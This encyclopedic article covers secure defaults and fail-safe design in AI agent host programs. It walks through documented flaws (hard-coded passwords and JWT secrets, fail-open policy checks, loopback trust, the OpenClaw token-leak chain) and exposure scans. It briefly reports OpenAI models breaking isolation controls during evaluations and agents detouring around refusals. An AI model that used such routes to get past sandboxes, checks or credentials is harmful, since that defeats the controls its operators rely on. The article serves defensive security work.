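# Secure defaults and fail-safe behaviour in AI agents

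## What are secure defaults and fail-safe behaviour in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as sending a message, changing a file or querying a database. Its configuration sets which accounts it may use, which folders it may open and which actions need a person's approval. If the software has no usable value for one of these settings, it uses a default. This can happen at installation, before anyone has chosen a value, or years later, when a setting has gone missing or the program cannot read it. Secure defaults permit little until someone deliberately permits more. Fail-safe behaviour means that when part of a running agent stops working, the failure causes as little harm as possible.

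An office agent might read its owner's mail, search the company's files and upload reports to a partner firm. The company requires a scan for confidential data before every upload, but the scanner is a separate service that can be down while the upload service still works. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents under failure, opens with nearly the same case. Before relying on this agent, the company would want to know what it permits right after installation, when nobody has named the partner or set a password, and what it permits when the scanner does not reply.

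### The parts of an agent and where their settings come from

A language model on its own only produces text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent: a program passes the model a prompt, carries out the action the model proposes, feeds the result back and repeats. This host program, which most of the literature calls the harness, holds the credentials, runs the tools and enforces the rules. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic divides its coding agent into Claude Code, the harness, and Claude, the model inside it.

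The same model can be far more dangerous in one host program than in another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke through isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations. Based on preliminary experiments, OpenAI later reported that the tendency to compromise systems outside the permitted scope could be more than 100 times lower with a production host program and system prompt than in its research set-up. Gertler and colleagues, who cite the figure, caution that it comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation. It also reflects several changes made together, so it doesn't show the effect of any single setting.

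Host programs differ widely in what they check. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven. The most minimal, Mini-SWE-Agent, limits cost and the number of steps, but neither limit depends on what a command does. OpenAI's Codex CLI has policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and operating-system isolation on three platforms. The study also compared eight of the programs over one quarter and found that rules of behaviour were moving from the written prompt into configuration, which makes default values more important.

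| Part | What it does in the office agent | Where its settings come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Proposes the next step | The vendor's training, and the instructions that the host program adds to each request |
| Host program | Runs the loop, permits or blocks each step | Start-up options, environment variables, a configuration file, built-in defaults |
| Tools | Search mail and files, upload a report | Their own code, and the host program's list of permitted tools |
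| Gateway | Lets the owner reach the agent from a phone, browser or chat account | Entries for address, port and login method, usually in the host program's configuration |
| Stored credentials | Open the mailbox, the file store and the partner's server | A secret store, an environment variable or, less carefully, the configuration file itself |
| Configuration files | Record most of the choices in this table | The installer, the owner, sometimes the agent |
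| Safety checks | Scan the report, ask a person | A policy, a time limit, the scanner's address |

A setting can have several possible sources, so the program needs an order of precedence. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that works as a gateway to many messaging channels, lists the order for its network port on its *Configuration* page. It uses the first value it finds in the start command, an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program), or the configuration file, in that order. If none of them sets the port, it uses the built-in default, 18789.

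The network address a program listens on matters more than the port, because it determines which machines can connect. On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same machine by default. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure* page, if the address is not set and the program detects that it is running in a container (an isolated package commonly used to run server software), it listens on every network interface. It then will not start unless an authentication method is in place. The configuration page, however, gives the local-only address as the default inside a container, so an administrator who reads only that page would expect less exposure than the other page describes.

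A missing setting and an unreadable one may also call for different treatment. OpenClaw can hold a GitHub credential for its control page. If the owner never set one, the program uses any GitHub token it finds in the environment variables. If the owner did set one but the program cannot retrieve it, the program stops there instead of using an unrelated credential. The same reasoning applies to the office agent. If the owner chose an account with limited access for the partner's server, falling back to an administrator password found in the environment would undo that choice.

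Some apparent settings are only text that the model may or may not follow, such as a line in the agent's instructions telling it always to scan before uploading. Gertler and colleagues say that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. They also distinguish two kinds of enforced limit that products tend to group together as security. A sandbox sets the technical boundary around what the agent's code can reach, while a permission model determines which actions inside that boundary need approval. If a sandbox lets the office agent contact only the partner's server, the agent can still send the partner a confidential file without breaching the sandbox.

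### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that requester may do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe a guard at a door in a wall who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor has. A person usually presents a password, while a program usually presents a token, a string that proves who it is or what it may do. The guard checks only the match, so he will also admit a stranger who has forged the token.

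In the office agent, this happens in two places. The owner authenticates to the gateway, and the host program then uses the credentials it holds to authenticate to the mailbox, the file store and the partner's server. The partner's server can check only the account, not whether the owner, an intruder or a misunderstanding set the agent going, so loose authorization at the gateway exposes everything behind it. In OpenClaw, anyone who presents the gateway's shared token over its web interface gets full operator rights, even if the request asks for narrower ones, so authentication alone determines what they can do. Limits on individual requests do take effect when the login method identifies the person.

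### The principle of fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it grants it. They argue for this by comparing the effects of mistakes, since somebody will overlook something in a large system. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake tends to admit someone who should have been kept out, and nobody notices in normal use.

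The company could write the office agent's upload rule in either form:

- Upload if the scanner has replied "clean".
- Upload unless the scanner has replied "confidential".

As long as the scanner replies either "clean" or "confidential", both rules give the same result on every file, so a test with a working scanner will not distinguish them. When the scanner is down and gives no reply, the rule that requires "clean" blocks the upload, while the rule that blocks only on "confidential" allows it. A missing setting has the same effect. An agent that may send only to listed partner addresses sends nothing if that list is empty, while an agent that may send anywhere except to blocked addresses can send to anyone if it has no blocklist. In each case, information is missing, and the form of the rule determines whether the program blocks or allows the action.

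Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about mistakes in design and implementation, so applying their argument to a scanner that has stopped working extends it slightly. They apply the principle of fail-safe defaults to a mechanism's inner workings as well as its outward appearance. Their principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access for authority, explicitly covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also present all eight of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

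Saltzer and Schroeder assume that people will quickly detect a wrongful refusal. That is plausible when the refusal annoys an employee, but less so when an agent is refused. The agent may try another route to the same goal, as in the case that Ma and colleagues describe, and then perhaps nobody hears about the refusal.

### When a safety check gives no answer

A safety check is any component that must approve an action or its content before the action goes ahead, such as a scanner, a classifier, a policy engine or a human reviewer. It can approve, refuse, or give no valid answer because it has crashed, timed out or returned something unreadable. An approval of an earlier version of a file is not valid either, because a later edit may have added what the scan was looking for. A system is fail-open if the action goes ahead when the check gives no valid answer, and fail-closed if the host program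 blocks the action. Neither term covers wrong answers, so if a scanner wrongly passes a confidential file as clean, the upload goes ahead under both designs.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, contains a check that fails open. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of the places where agent programs hand a decision to a model, examines an optional component that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer allow, deny or ask the user, but the code treats an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request as "allow". Five of the six paths through the code permit the call. If a tool has no policy, the model judges the call against an empty one, which also favours permission. Two later guards are designed to fail closed when a checker reports an error, but they never trigger because this component has already converted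 the error into an ordinary approval.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes an authorization gate for robots controlled by a language model. The gate rejects ordinary mission actions if a signature is invalid, a field is missing, the data are stale or the policy checker throws an error. The gate must also be on the mandatory path to the motors. A controller that carried out the model's raw command whenever the gate crashed would be fail-open, however strict the gate's own code.

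A robot that refused every command could stay clamped on somebody's arm. The design therefore authorizes a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, and asking a person for help. A robot at rest and exerting no force is in a safe state, the predefined condition in which a failed system does the least harm. Engineers of physical machinery have long experience of choosing safe states. A restricted mode similarly limits an agent to a reduced set of permissions, which the host program imposes while a protection is missing. In restricted mode, the office agent might still read mail and search files but be unable to upload, leaving finished reports in a queue until the scanner is available again.

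### Why fail-closed is not always fail-safe

Fail-closed and fail-safe mean different things, though they are easy to confuse when the subject is confidential data, because blocking access is so often harmless there. An electric lock on a fire exit shows the difference. A lock that stays locked when the power fails is fail-closed. This is the right behaviour against burglars, but it traps people inside during a fire, which may be what cut the power. A lock that releases when the power fails lets people escape, but it also allows anyone outside to enter.

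A well-designed emergency exit treats the two directions differently. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets insiders out in an emergency but does not let outsiders in. Whether to fail open or closed can be decided only for a particular action, once we know who would be hurt if it goes ahead and who if it does not.

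Blocking can do harm in software too, including to security. Saltzer and Schroeder count unauthorized denial of use as a violation, alongside unauthorized release and alteration of information, so an attacker who can disable a fail-closed check can stop the work behind it. For a similar reason, OpenClaw's login limits never lock out the machine on which the gateway runs. Repeated wrong passwords from that machine only cause delays, because a lockout could block the owner's own command line. This exception weakens protection against a hostile program on that machine.

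The partner may have to wait an afternoon if the office agent holds back a quarterly report until the scanner recovers. But if the report warns of a contaminated batch that the partner is already selling, holding it back could do more harm than a leak would. A company that wants such a warning to be sent has to arrange this beforehand, for instance by naming someone who can read the report and approve the upload while the scanner is down.

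## How can default credentials and tokens be spoofed?

If the company names someone to approve urgent uploads while the scanner is down, the host program must be able to verify that an approval came from that person. Spoofing means impersonating a user, agent or service. It rarely takes code-breaking, because the secret often comes with the software and anyone can look it up. Agent platforms disclosed many such flaws in 2025 and 2026, most with a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities).

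### A published default password

Langflow, a visual tool for building agent workflows, created an administrator account with a built-in username and password in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.1 (CVE-2026-13446). The program enforced this login at start-up even when the operator had supplied different credentials, according to IBM's security bulletin of 14 July 2026, *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal*.

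In *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, the security firm Horizon3.ai describes how Langflow's default administrator account could remain after an attempt to remove it. Langflow came with automatic login switched on, which made every visitor an administrator. When an operator switched it off, a clean-up routine should have deleted the default account. But the routine skipped any account with a recorded last login, presumably to protect accounts that people needed, and automatic login had already recorded a login for the default account during ordinary use. The server therefore still accepted the published password, and anyone who used it could read and change every workflow and run code on the machine.

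Version 1.10.2 fixes this. The general fix is to ship without a working account and have the operator create one. The Langflow case also calls for a test that developers can easily forget, in which they harden an installation already in use and then try the old password.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-78573* (2026) reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.7 of ContextForge, IBM's gateway between agents and their tools, have default credentials that could give a remote attacker administrative access.

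### A shared default signing secret

An operator may at least wonder about a default password on seeing the login page. A default signing secret is easier to miss because nobody ever types it. Suppose the office agent's gateway gives each employee a JSON Web Token (JWT) after login. It has three parts, joined by dots:

```
header    {"alg": "HS256", "typ": "JWT"}
payload   {"sub": "clerk", "role": "reader", "aud": "office-agent", "exp": 1791334800}
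tag       HMAC(secret, header.payload)
```

The header specifies the algorithm, here HMAC with the hash function SHA-256. The payload contains the token's owner (`sub`), what the holder may do (`role`), which server should accept the token (`aud`, the audience) and when it expires, in seconds since 1970 (`exp`). The gateway encodes both parts as plain characters before joining them. Anyone who holds the token can read both parts, because this encoding is not encryption.

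The tag comes from a hash that takes a key:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the encoded text header.payload, H is SHA-256, and K is the signing secret, padded to the length of one hash block. ipad and opad are fixed byte patterns from the published standard, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and ‖ joins two strings. When the gateway receives a token, it recomputes the tag from the header and payload using its own copy of K. If the result matches the tag in the token, and the expiry time and audience are valid, the gateway grants whatever role is listed in the payload. It typically keeps no list of the tokens it has issued.

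A clerk who changes `reader` to `admin` in the payload cannot compute the matching tag without K, so the gateway rejects the edited token. But if K is a value from the program's public source code, the clerk can compute the same tag the gateway would, because the clerk knows or controls every other input to the formula. A correct tag proves only that someone who knew K computed it over this text, not that anyone logged in. A stranger with no account can therefore write the whole payload from scratch and compute its tag on their own computer, which leaves no failed login in the gateway's records.

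The safety of a secret depends on how many values it could have as far as the attacker knows. If there are N equally likely values, trying them one at a time takes (N + 1)/2 attempts on average. For 32 random bytes, N is 2²⁵⁶, which is far too many to try. For a secret printed in the source code, N is 1, and making the string longer doesn't help because the attacker can simply copy it. Removing it from the public code helps little if every customer still receives the same string with the software, because one leak can then give attackers access to every installation.

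A secret that the operator makes up differs between installations, but it may be easy to guess. Anyone who has one valid token can test guesses against its tag offline, where no login limit applies, and an ordinary computer can try 100,000 common words in about a second. So the secret has to be random as well as different in each installation.

Flowise, another builder of agent workflows, fell short of this until version 3.1.0 (CVE-2026-56271). VulnCheck's *Flowise Weak Default JWT Secrets in Authentication Middleware* reports that Flowise read its signing secrets from environment variables and silently used publicly known values if nobody had set them, so an attacker could forge a token for any user, including administrators. The code, reproduced in GCVE's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-CC4F-HJPJ-G9P8* (2026), uses JavaScript's "or" operator, which treats an empty variable like an absent one.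 The expected audience and issuer (the server listed as the token's source) also had built-in values, so tokens from one unconfigured installation would pass those checks on another.

Flowise also had a default for the secret that signs session cookies, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56278* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A third default protected the user and workspace identifiers inside each token. GCVE's *GHSA-m7mq-85xj-9x33* (2026) notes that decrypting these identifiers doesn't by itself grant access, because the signature is separate. In an installation that still used all the defaults, however, an attacker would also have known the signing secret. The advisory recommends that the application require an explicit, strong random secret.

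A start-up check on a signing secret has to reject published values as well as empty ones, unless the program generates its own secret on first run. clawvet, a self-hosted scanning service, had a fallback secret in its code and the same value in its sample settings file, according to VulnCheck's *clawvet < 0.7.5 Hard-coded JWT Secret Session Forgery*. Operators commonly copy such a file and change only what they need, which leaves the setting filled in with a public value. To impersonate a particular clawvet user, an attacker also needed that user's identifier for the token payload, which the server gave to anyone who requested the scan records.

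Arcade MCP builds servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66454* (2025) reports that before version 1.5.4, normal start-up neither checked nor replaced the default secret, so an attacker could use a forged token to list and call a server's tools. If the office agent's upload tool ran on such a server, an attacker could call it directly, bypassing any scan that the host program enforces.

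Randomly generated secrets can also leak. IBM also reported a flaw that let attackers read files on a Langflow server, including signing secrets. For a ContextForge flaw that exposed credentials, IBM tells operators to replace the signing secret as well as upgrade, because someone who had stolen the old secret could still make valid tokens after an upgrade alone. Replacing the secret invalidates everything signed with the old one, including forged tokens, so everyone has to log in again.

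### Authentication that an empty setting switches off

Some programs check the token in a request only if their configuration contains a token to compare it with. This is convenient on a developer's laptop, but on a server, a misspelled setting name or a lost configuration file also disables the check, and every request passes. Like the upload rule that blocks only on the answer "confidential", this login rule allows access when the value it needs is missing.

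Langflow had automatic login on by default. While it was on, the server gave an administrator's token valid for 365 days to anyone who could reach it over the network. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) lists this as CVE-2026-9103, which affects versions up to 1.10.0. Langflow's default cross-origin rules, which determine whether one website may read another server's replies, were loose enough that an unrelated website could collect such a token through a visitor's browser.

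Requiring a login would not have blocked that second route. VulnCheck's *Langflow <= 1.6.9 CORS Misconfiguration to Token Hijack & RCE* describes an earlier attack chain in which a hostile web page took over an account by making requests with the cookies of a properly logged-in user.

Version 1.10.1 fixed the automatic tokens on 2 July 2026, but it still contained the default administrator account, which IBM disclosed twelve days later. Signed tokens that attackers obtained before the upgrade normally stay valid until they expire, so an operator whose server was reachable would do well to change the signing secret too. To prevent this kind of flaw, a program has to treat a missing credential as an error, as OpenClaw does when it refuses to start in a container without an authentication method. Developers can still choose to run without a login, but they have to set that option explicitly.

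### Trust in connections from the same machine

A computer can connect to itself through the loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, which other machines cannot reach directly. Developers often relax a program's login rules for loopback connections because they assume that anyone who can run software on the machine already controls it. This assumption fails when another program on the machine makes connections on behalf of outsiders.

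A reverse proxy accepts requests from the internet and forwards them to a program behind it. In small installations, both often run on one machine, so the program receives every request from 127.0.0.1, wherever the request originated. The proxy can add a header with the original address, but callers can also write that header themselves. The program should therefore trust the header only if the request came through a proxy that the operator has listed and that proxy overwrites whatever the caller put there. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide*, a security vendor's blog post, lists proxies of this kind among the causes of exposure in ClawdBot, the original name of OpenClaw.

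A messaging service notifies an agent of a new message with a request called a webhook, which it signs so that the agent can check the sender. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), which classifies 470 advisories against OpenClaw, reports that some of OpenClaw's adapters skipped the signature check for traffic from loopback or a proxy. In real deployments, this amounted to switching the check off. For the telephone and messaging service Twilio, the exception was a documented option, described as "less secure". The fix removes the exception, so the adapter checks every signature.

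A web browser makes connections on behalf of the websites its user visits. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, showed that a website could use these connections to attack OpenClaw's gateway on the visitor's own machine. Browsers limit what one site may read from another, but they leave it to the server to check which site is opening a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open. In early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox set-ups let a page open a WebSocket to loopback (the user's own machine) without asking the user, while Safari blocked it.

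OpenClaw's gateway checked which site a connection came from only if the caller identified itself as the control page or the chat widget. A hostile page could identify itself as the command-line program and skip the check. Because the connection came from loopback, the gateway also approved the new device without asking the owner, and it did not count wrong passwords. In Luz's tests, a page made over 300 guesses a second, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. Under the gateway's ordinary limit of ten attempts followed by a five-minute lockout, the same list would have taken more than three days.

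Luz, who leads research at the security firm Oasis, concludes that an attacker could easily guess a password chosen by a human. The project's own advisory, listed in a database of open-source vulnerabilities as OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), is more reserved. It calls the flaw serious but conditional, since the owner has to open a hostile page and the gateway has to use a guessable password. Many owners will meet both conditions, but they can easily avoid the second by using a long random token instead of a password. Even at 300 guesses a second, an attacker could not feasibly guess the token.

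Version 2026.2.25 checks the calling site for all direct browser connections, limits guesses from browsers even on loopback, and no longer silently pairs a new device at a web page's request. The fix did not change how connections through a trusted proxy work. In March, OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) reported a separate problem with untrusted websites in trusted-proxy mode, which version 2026.3.11 fixes. Langflow has also had a problem with local trust. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* reports that an attacker could bypass a restriction to local callers and create MCP server configurations.

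### Names and labels that the caller fills in

The hostile page in Luz's attack got past one check by stating a false client type. Many of OpenClaw's lists of permitted senders had a similar weakness. Suwansathit and colleagues examined thirteen advisories in which an adapter checked a name the sender could change against the list.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name. OpenClaw accepted a match on either. If the owner had permitted `alice`, any other user of that chat server could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent instructions. Telegram usernames created a similar problem because a user can give one up and someone else can then register it, gaining any permission that an agent's owner had attached to it. The developers' automated tests for these matches passed because they checked only that matching by name worked,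 not whether it was safe.

The fix mostly deleted code, so that access depends only on the permanent identifier. On Telegram, this would have locked out people whom owners had listed by username, so the project added a command that looks up the numeric identifier for each listed name. The command finds whoever holds the name when it runs. If that is no longer the person the owner meant to list, the command would make the wrong person's access permanent, so owners should still check the results.

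Another agent can pass for the user in the same way. OpenClaw lets one agent session send a message to another, and it used to store such messages under the label "user", because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between user and assistant. Neither the receiving model nor the functions that build the agent's long-term memory could distinguish these messages from the owner's. Someone who had manipulated one agent could then instruct any other agent it was allowed to contact. The project kept the label but added a separate field for the message's origin, with a fixed set of permitted values. An enforced rule now makes the memory functions skip messages from other sessions, but the model only receives a short note in front of each message, which may not change its behaviour.

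According to GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026), a request with a certain header could bypass the token check in Kuadrant's MCP gateway and go on to whatever server the caller named. The only other requirement was a second header with a shared value, and the default for that value was in the gateway's public code. A header that bypasses authentication should have an effect only if the gateway itself has set it, which the gateway can ensure by removing that header from all incoming requests.

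### Valid tokens sent to the wrong server

Most tokens are bearer tokens, meaning that whoever holds one can use it. An attacker who obtains one does not need to forge anything, so a strong signing secret offers no protection.

The `aud` field protects against part of this risk. If the partner's server receives a token for the office agent and presents it to the company's file store, the file store should reject it because the token was issued for a different audience. Without that check, any service that receives a user's token could use it at every other service that accepts the same signatures. The audience check doesn't help if the thief uses the token at the server it was issued for. To prevent that, the program has to check the destination before it sends the token.

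GitLab's *GHSA-7vwx-582j-j332* describes how OpenClaw's Microsoft Teams extension downloaded attachments and, if a server refused the request, tried again with a bearer token attached. The extension compared only the end of the server's name with its list of permitted hosts, and the list included domains under which many unrelated customers have their own addresses. A message with a link to one of those addresses could therefore cause the extension to send the token there. Agents need separate lists for hosts they may download from and hosts that may receive their credentials, because a host that is acceptable for downloads may not be safe to trust with a token.

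The best-known case is CVE-2026-25253, in the control page through which an owner operates OpenClaw's gateway from a browser. The page kept the gateway's token in the browser to spare the owner from entering it every time. It also read the gateway's address from the link that opened it. As the project's advisory sets out in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), this combination allowed the following attack:

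1. An owner who has used the control page before clicks a crafted link or visits a hostile website.
2. The control page opens with a gateway address that the attacker chose, and connects to it at once without asking.
3. The page includes the stored token in its connection message, so the attacker's server receives it.
4. The attacker presents the token to the owner's real gateway and gets an operator's rights.
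5. With those rights, the attacker relaxes the sandbox and tool policies and runs commands on the machine.

Restricting the gateway to loopback did not help, because the control page sent the token out through an ordinary outgoing connection and the owner's browser could then serve as a bridge to the local gateway. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits the discovery to André Baptista and Mav Levin and dates its disclosure to 30 January 2026. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* names researchers at the firm DepthFirst and dates public disclosure to 3 February, shortly after the patch.

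Since version 2026.1.29, the owner has to confirm a new gateway address before the page connects, so a link can't expose the token without the owner's approval. This works as long as the owner recognises a strange address. Another fix, made in March, left fewer copies of the token to steal. According to CVELogic's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage*, the control page now keeps the token only in the current tab's memory and deletes copies that older versions had stored.

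The agent's tools had the same weakness, and the project fixed it in code without relying on a person's judgement. Suwansathit and colleagues show that a tool call proposed by the model could contain a gateway address, which the program used after only trimming the spaces around it. The new code builds a list of acceptable addresses when it runs: loopback addresses on the gateway's configured port and the operator's configured remote gateway, if there is one. Any other address causes an error before the program connects. For outgoing messages, the program now ignores any address in the request and uses the configured one. A separate advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), covers these changes, which arrived in version 2026.2.14, two weeks after the fix to the control page.

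Opinions differ on how serious the tool-call flaw was. The advisory describes it mainly as a way to make the host try to connect to addresses it should not contact, and states that in typical set-ups only authenticated operators or trusted automation can trigger it. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one connection attempt was enough to capture the token, since the program sends it during the opening exchange. The advisory's point about who can trigger the flaw is also less reassuring for an agent than for ordinary software, because the model fills in the tool call and may do so after reading a web page or message in which an attacker has planted instructions.

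A stolen token could do more damage because anyone who could run commands through the gateway could also edit the list of commands that need no approval. A thief could add a command to the list and then run it. The project removed the functions for editing the list from this remote route, which limits the harm if another defence against theft fails.

Two later advisories show that many parts of a program can choose where credentials are sent. In April, OSV's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's remote set-up kept a server address after the user had declined to trust it, then sent the gateway credentials there. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described message forwarding that could send credentials to a loopback address supplied by the model. Loopback is safe only if the gateway is the program listening at that address, and another program on the same machine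 may be using it instead. All of these flaws would be harder to introduce if one piece of code held both the credential and its permitted destination, and no other code could send the credential.

### Which flaw is ClawJacked?

Publications disagree on what "ClawJacked" refers to. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang et al., 2026) uses it for CVE-2026-25253, the token leak, and attributes that leak to relaxed authentication on loopback. TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* uses it for the password-guessing flaw that Oasis found. The project's advisory for the password flaw thanks an Oasis researcher, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) lists that flaw under a separate number. The name ClawJacked therefore belongs to CVE-2026-32025, as do the loopback exemptions.

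| | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-32025 (ClawJacked) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker gets | The gateway's stored token | The gateway's password |
| How | The control page sends the token to an address from a link | A hostile page guesses passwords through the owner's browser |
| Main condition | The owner has logged in to the control page | The gateway uses a guessable password |
| Would a long random secret help? | No, the attacker receives it whole | Yes |
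| First repaired version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

An owner who mistook CVE-2026-25253 for ClawJacked and updated to version 2026.1.29 would still have had a gateway that let any website guess its password.

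## How common are insecure defaults, and what harm have they done?

Nobody keeps a register of installed agents, so most estimates of how common these flaws are come from internet scans. A scanner contacts many addresses, looks for replies typical of a particular program, and sometimes checks whether the program requires a login. Any service that replies is exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it, but it may still require a password or hold nothing that anyone would want.

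### Exposed OpenClaw gateways

In February 2026 the security firm SecurityScorecard reported 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances on 28,663 internet addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, 63% of the deployments were vulnerable, and attackers could run their own code on 12,812 instances. That is only 32% of the instances, so the 63% must include other kinds of flaw or use a different total. SecurityScorecard's own report, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives the vulnerable share as 35.4%.

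Timing may explain part of the difference. The firm found more than 40,000 instances in its first 24 hours of scanning, and its public dashboard changes every 15 minutes. Heal Security, citing the same team, gives 42,900 addresses. All these figures are for control panels that anyone can reach from a browser, but a reachable panel may still require the gateway's token before it does anything.

### MCP servers with and without a login

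Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the security firm Knostic found 1,862 exposed MCP servers by searching Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, with more than 100 filters. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to a visitor without credentials. The larger figure is widely repeated as the number of servers without authentication. Anvilogic, another security firm, quoted both numbers correctly in 2025, but by January 2026 Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* was reporting that all 1,862 ran without authentication.

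Knostic had mapped servers that answered an opening request without credentials, which favours open ones, so its result of 119 out of 119 is not a reliable measure of how common open servers are. In a random sample, that result would suggest that at most 2 or 3% of servers were protected. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share of open servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidates from two search engines, contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 required a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard through which a user logs in and grants a program limited access.

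Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and reports in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% lacked OAuth. That figure may include servers that check credentials in other ways. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, nearly 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but many of those required a fixed token or key instead.

The internet-scanning company Censys began collecting data on MCP on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of the increase probably came from the scanner finding servers that were already running.

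### Scans of other AI services

In the spring of 2026, the security firm Intruder scanned about one million services. It chose hosts by name, searching public records of website certificates for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or mentioned popular AI programs. The million is the number of services scanned, and far fewer turned out to be open. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, gives results for four products:

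| Product | Reachable | Without a login | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ollama, which runs language models on the owner's machine | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% |
| Langflow | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI, a chat page for such models | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

People set up all four products on the same kinds of server, so the software itself probably explains much of the gap between 31% and 0.2%. Ollama has no built-in login, so an operator who wants one has to put another program in front of it.

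*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 11 September 2026) reports that the company Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which refuses web requests without valid credentials. Many programs instead load a page for everyone and ask for a password there, so the share without any login may be well below 98%.

Exposure is also growing. In October, Sabin (2026) reported in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet had increased by 63% in nine months, according to Censys. That figure includes services their owners meant to be public.

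### Why the totals are hard to interpret

Counting internet addresses is an unreliable way to count installations. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every IPv4 address daily for a year, up to 13 February 2026. They found Ollama on 152,137 addresses, but only 16,059 of them responded on the last day. About a quarter appeared in only one daily scan. Some of those machines were switched off or secured, and others may have returned under a new address and been counted twice. Address counts can also be too low, since Censys found 177 MCP services behind a single address.

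Some exposed services are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Censys describes a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" that offered what looked like production settings and API keys on 18 hosts. None of the data appeared to be real, and Censys thinks the server was most likely a decoy or a fabricated test.

Counts of dangerous-sounding tools and suspected code flaws may overstate the risk. About 90 of the MCP services that Censys found had tools with names like `run_command`, but Censys didn't test whether they worked, because running them could have meant breaking into someone's machine. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a study of more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code, found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI system had identified were exploitable. The firm estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw.

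Most of the firms behind these counts sell products that find or fix exposed systems, so they have a reason to lead with the largest number. In May, The Hacker News published a version of Intruder's findings as a partner contribution that ended by recommending Intruder's product. The article mentions over 90 open instances but not the 2,650 reachable Flowise servers, and it omits Open WebUI, which had the best result.

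Scans can also undercount insecure defaults. A scan that only checks for a login page would count a Flowise server as protected even if the server signs its tokens with the published default secret. To detect this flaw from outside, a scanner would have to forge a token and use it, which researchers generally can't do without permission.

Internet scans also miss agents on internal networks. The security firm Arrakis examined thousands of agents inside its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, such as a web address that starts the agent for anyone who knows it. It also reports that 19% had keys in their configuration that never expired, though the two groups may overlap. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their access.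 Arrakis is also a vendor, and its customers may not be typical.

### What people report about OpenClaw

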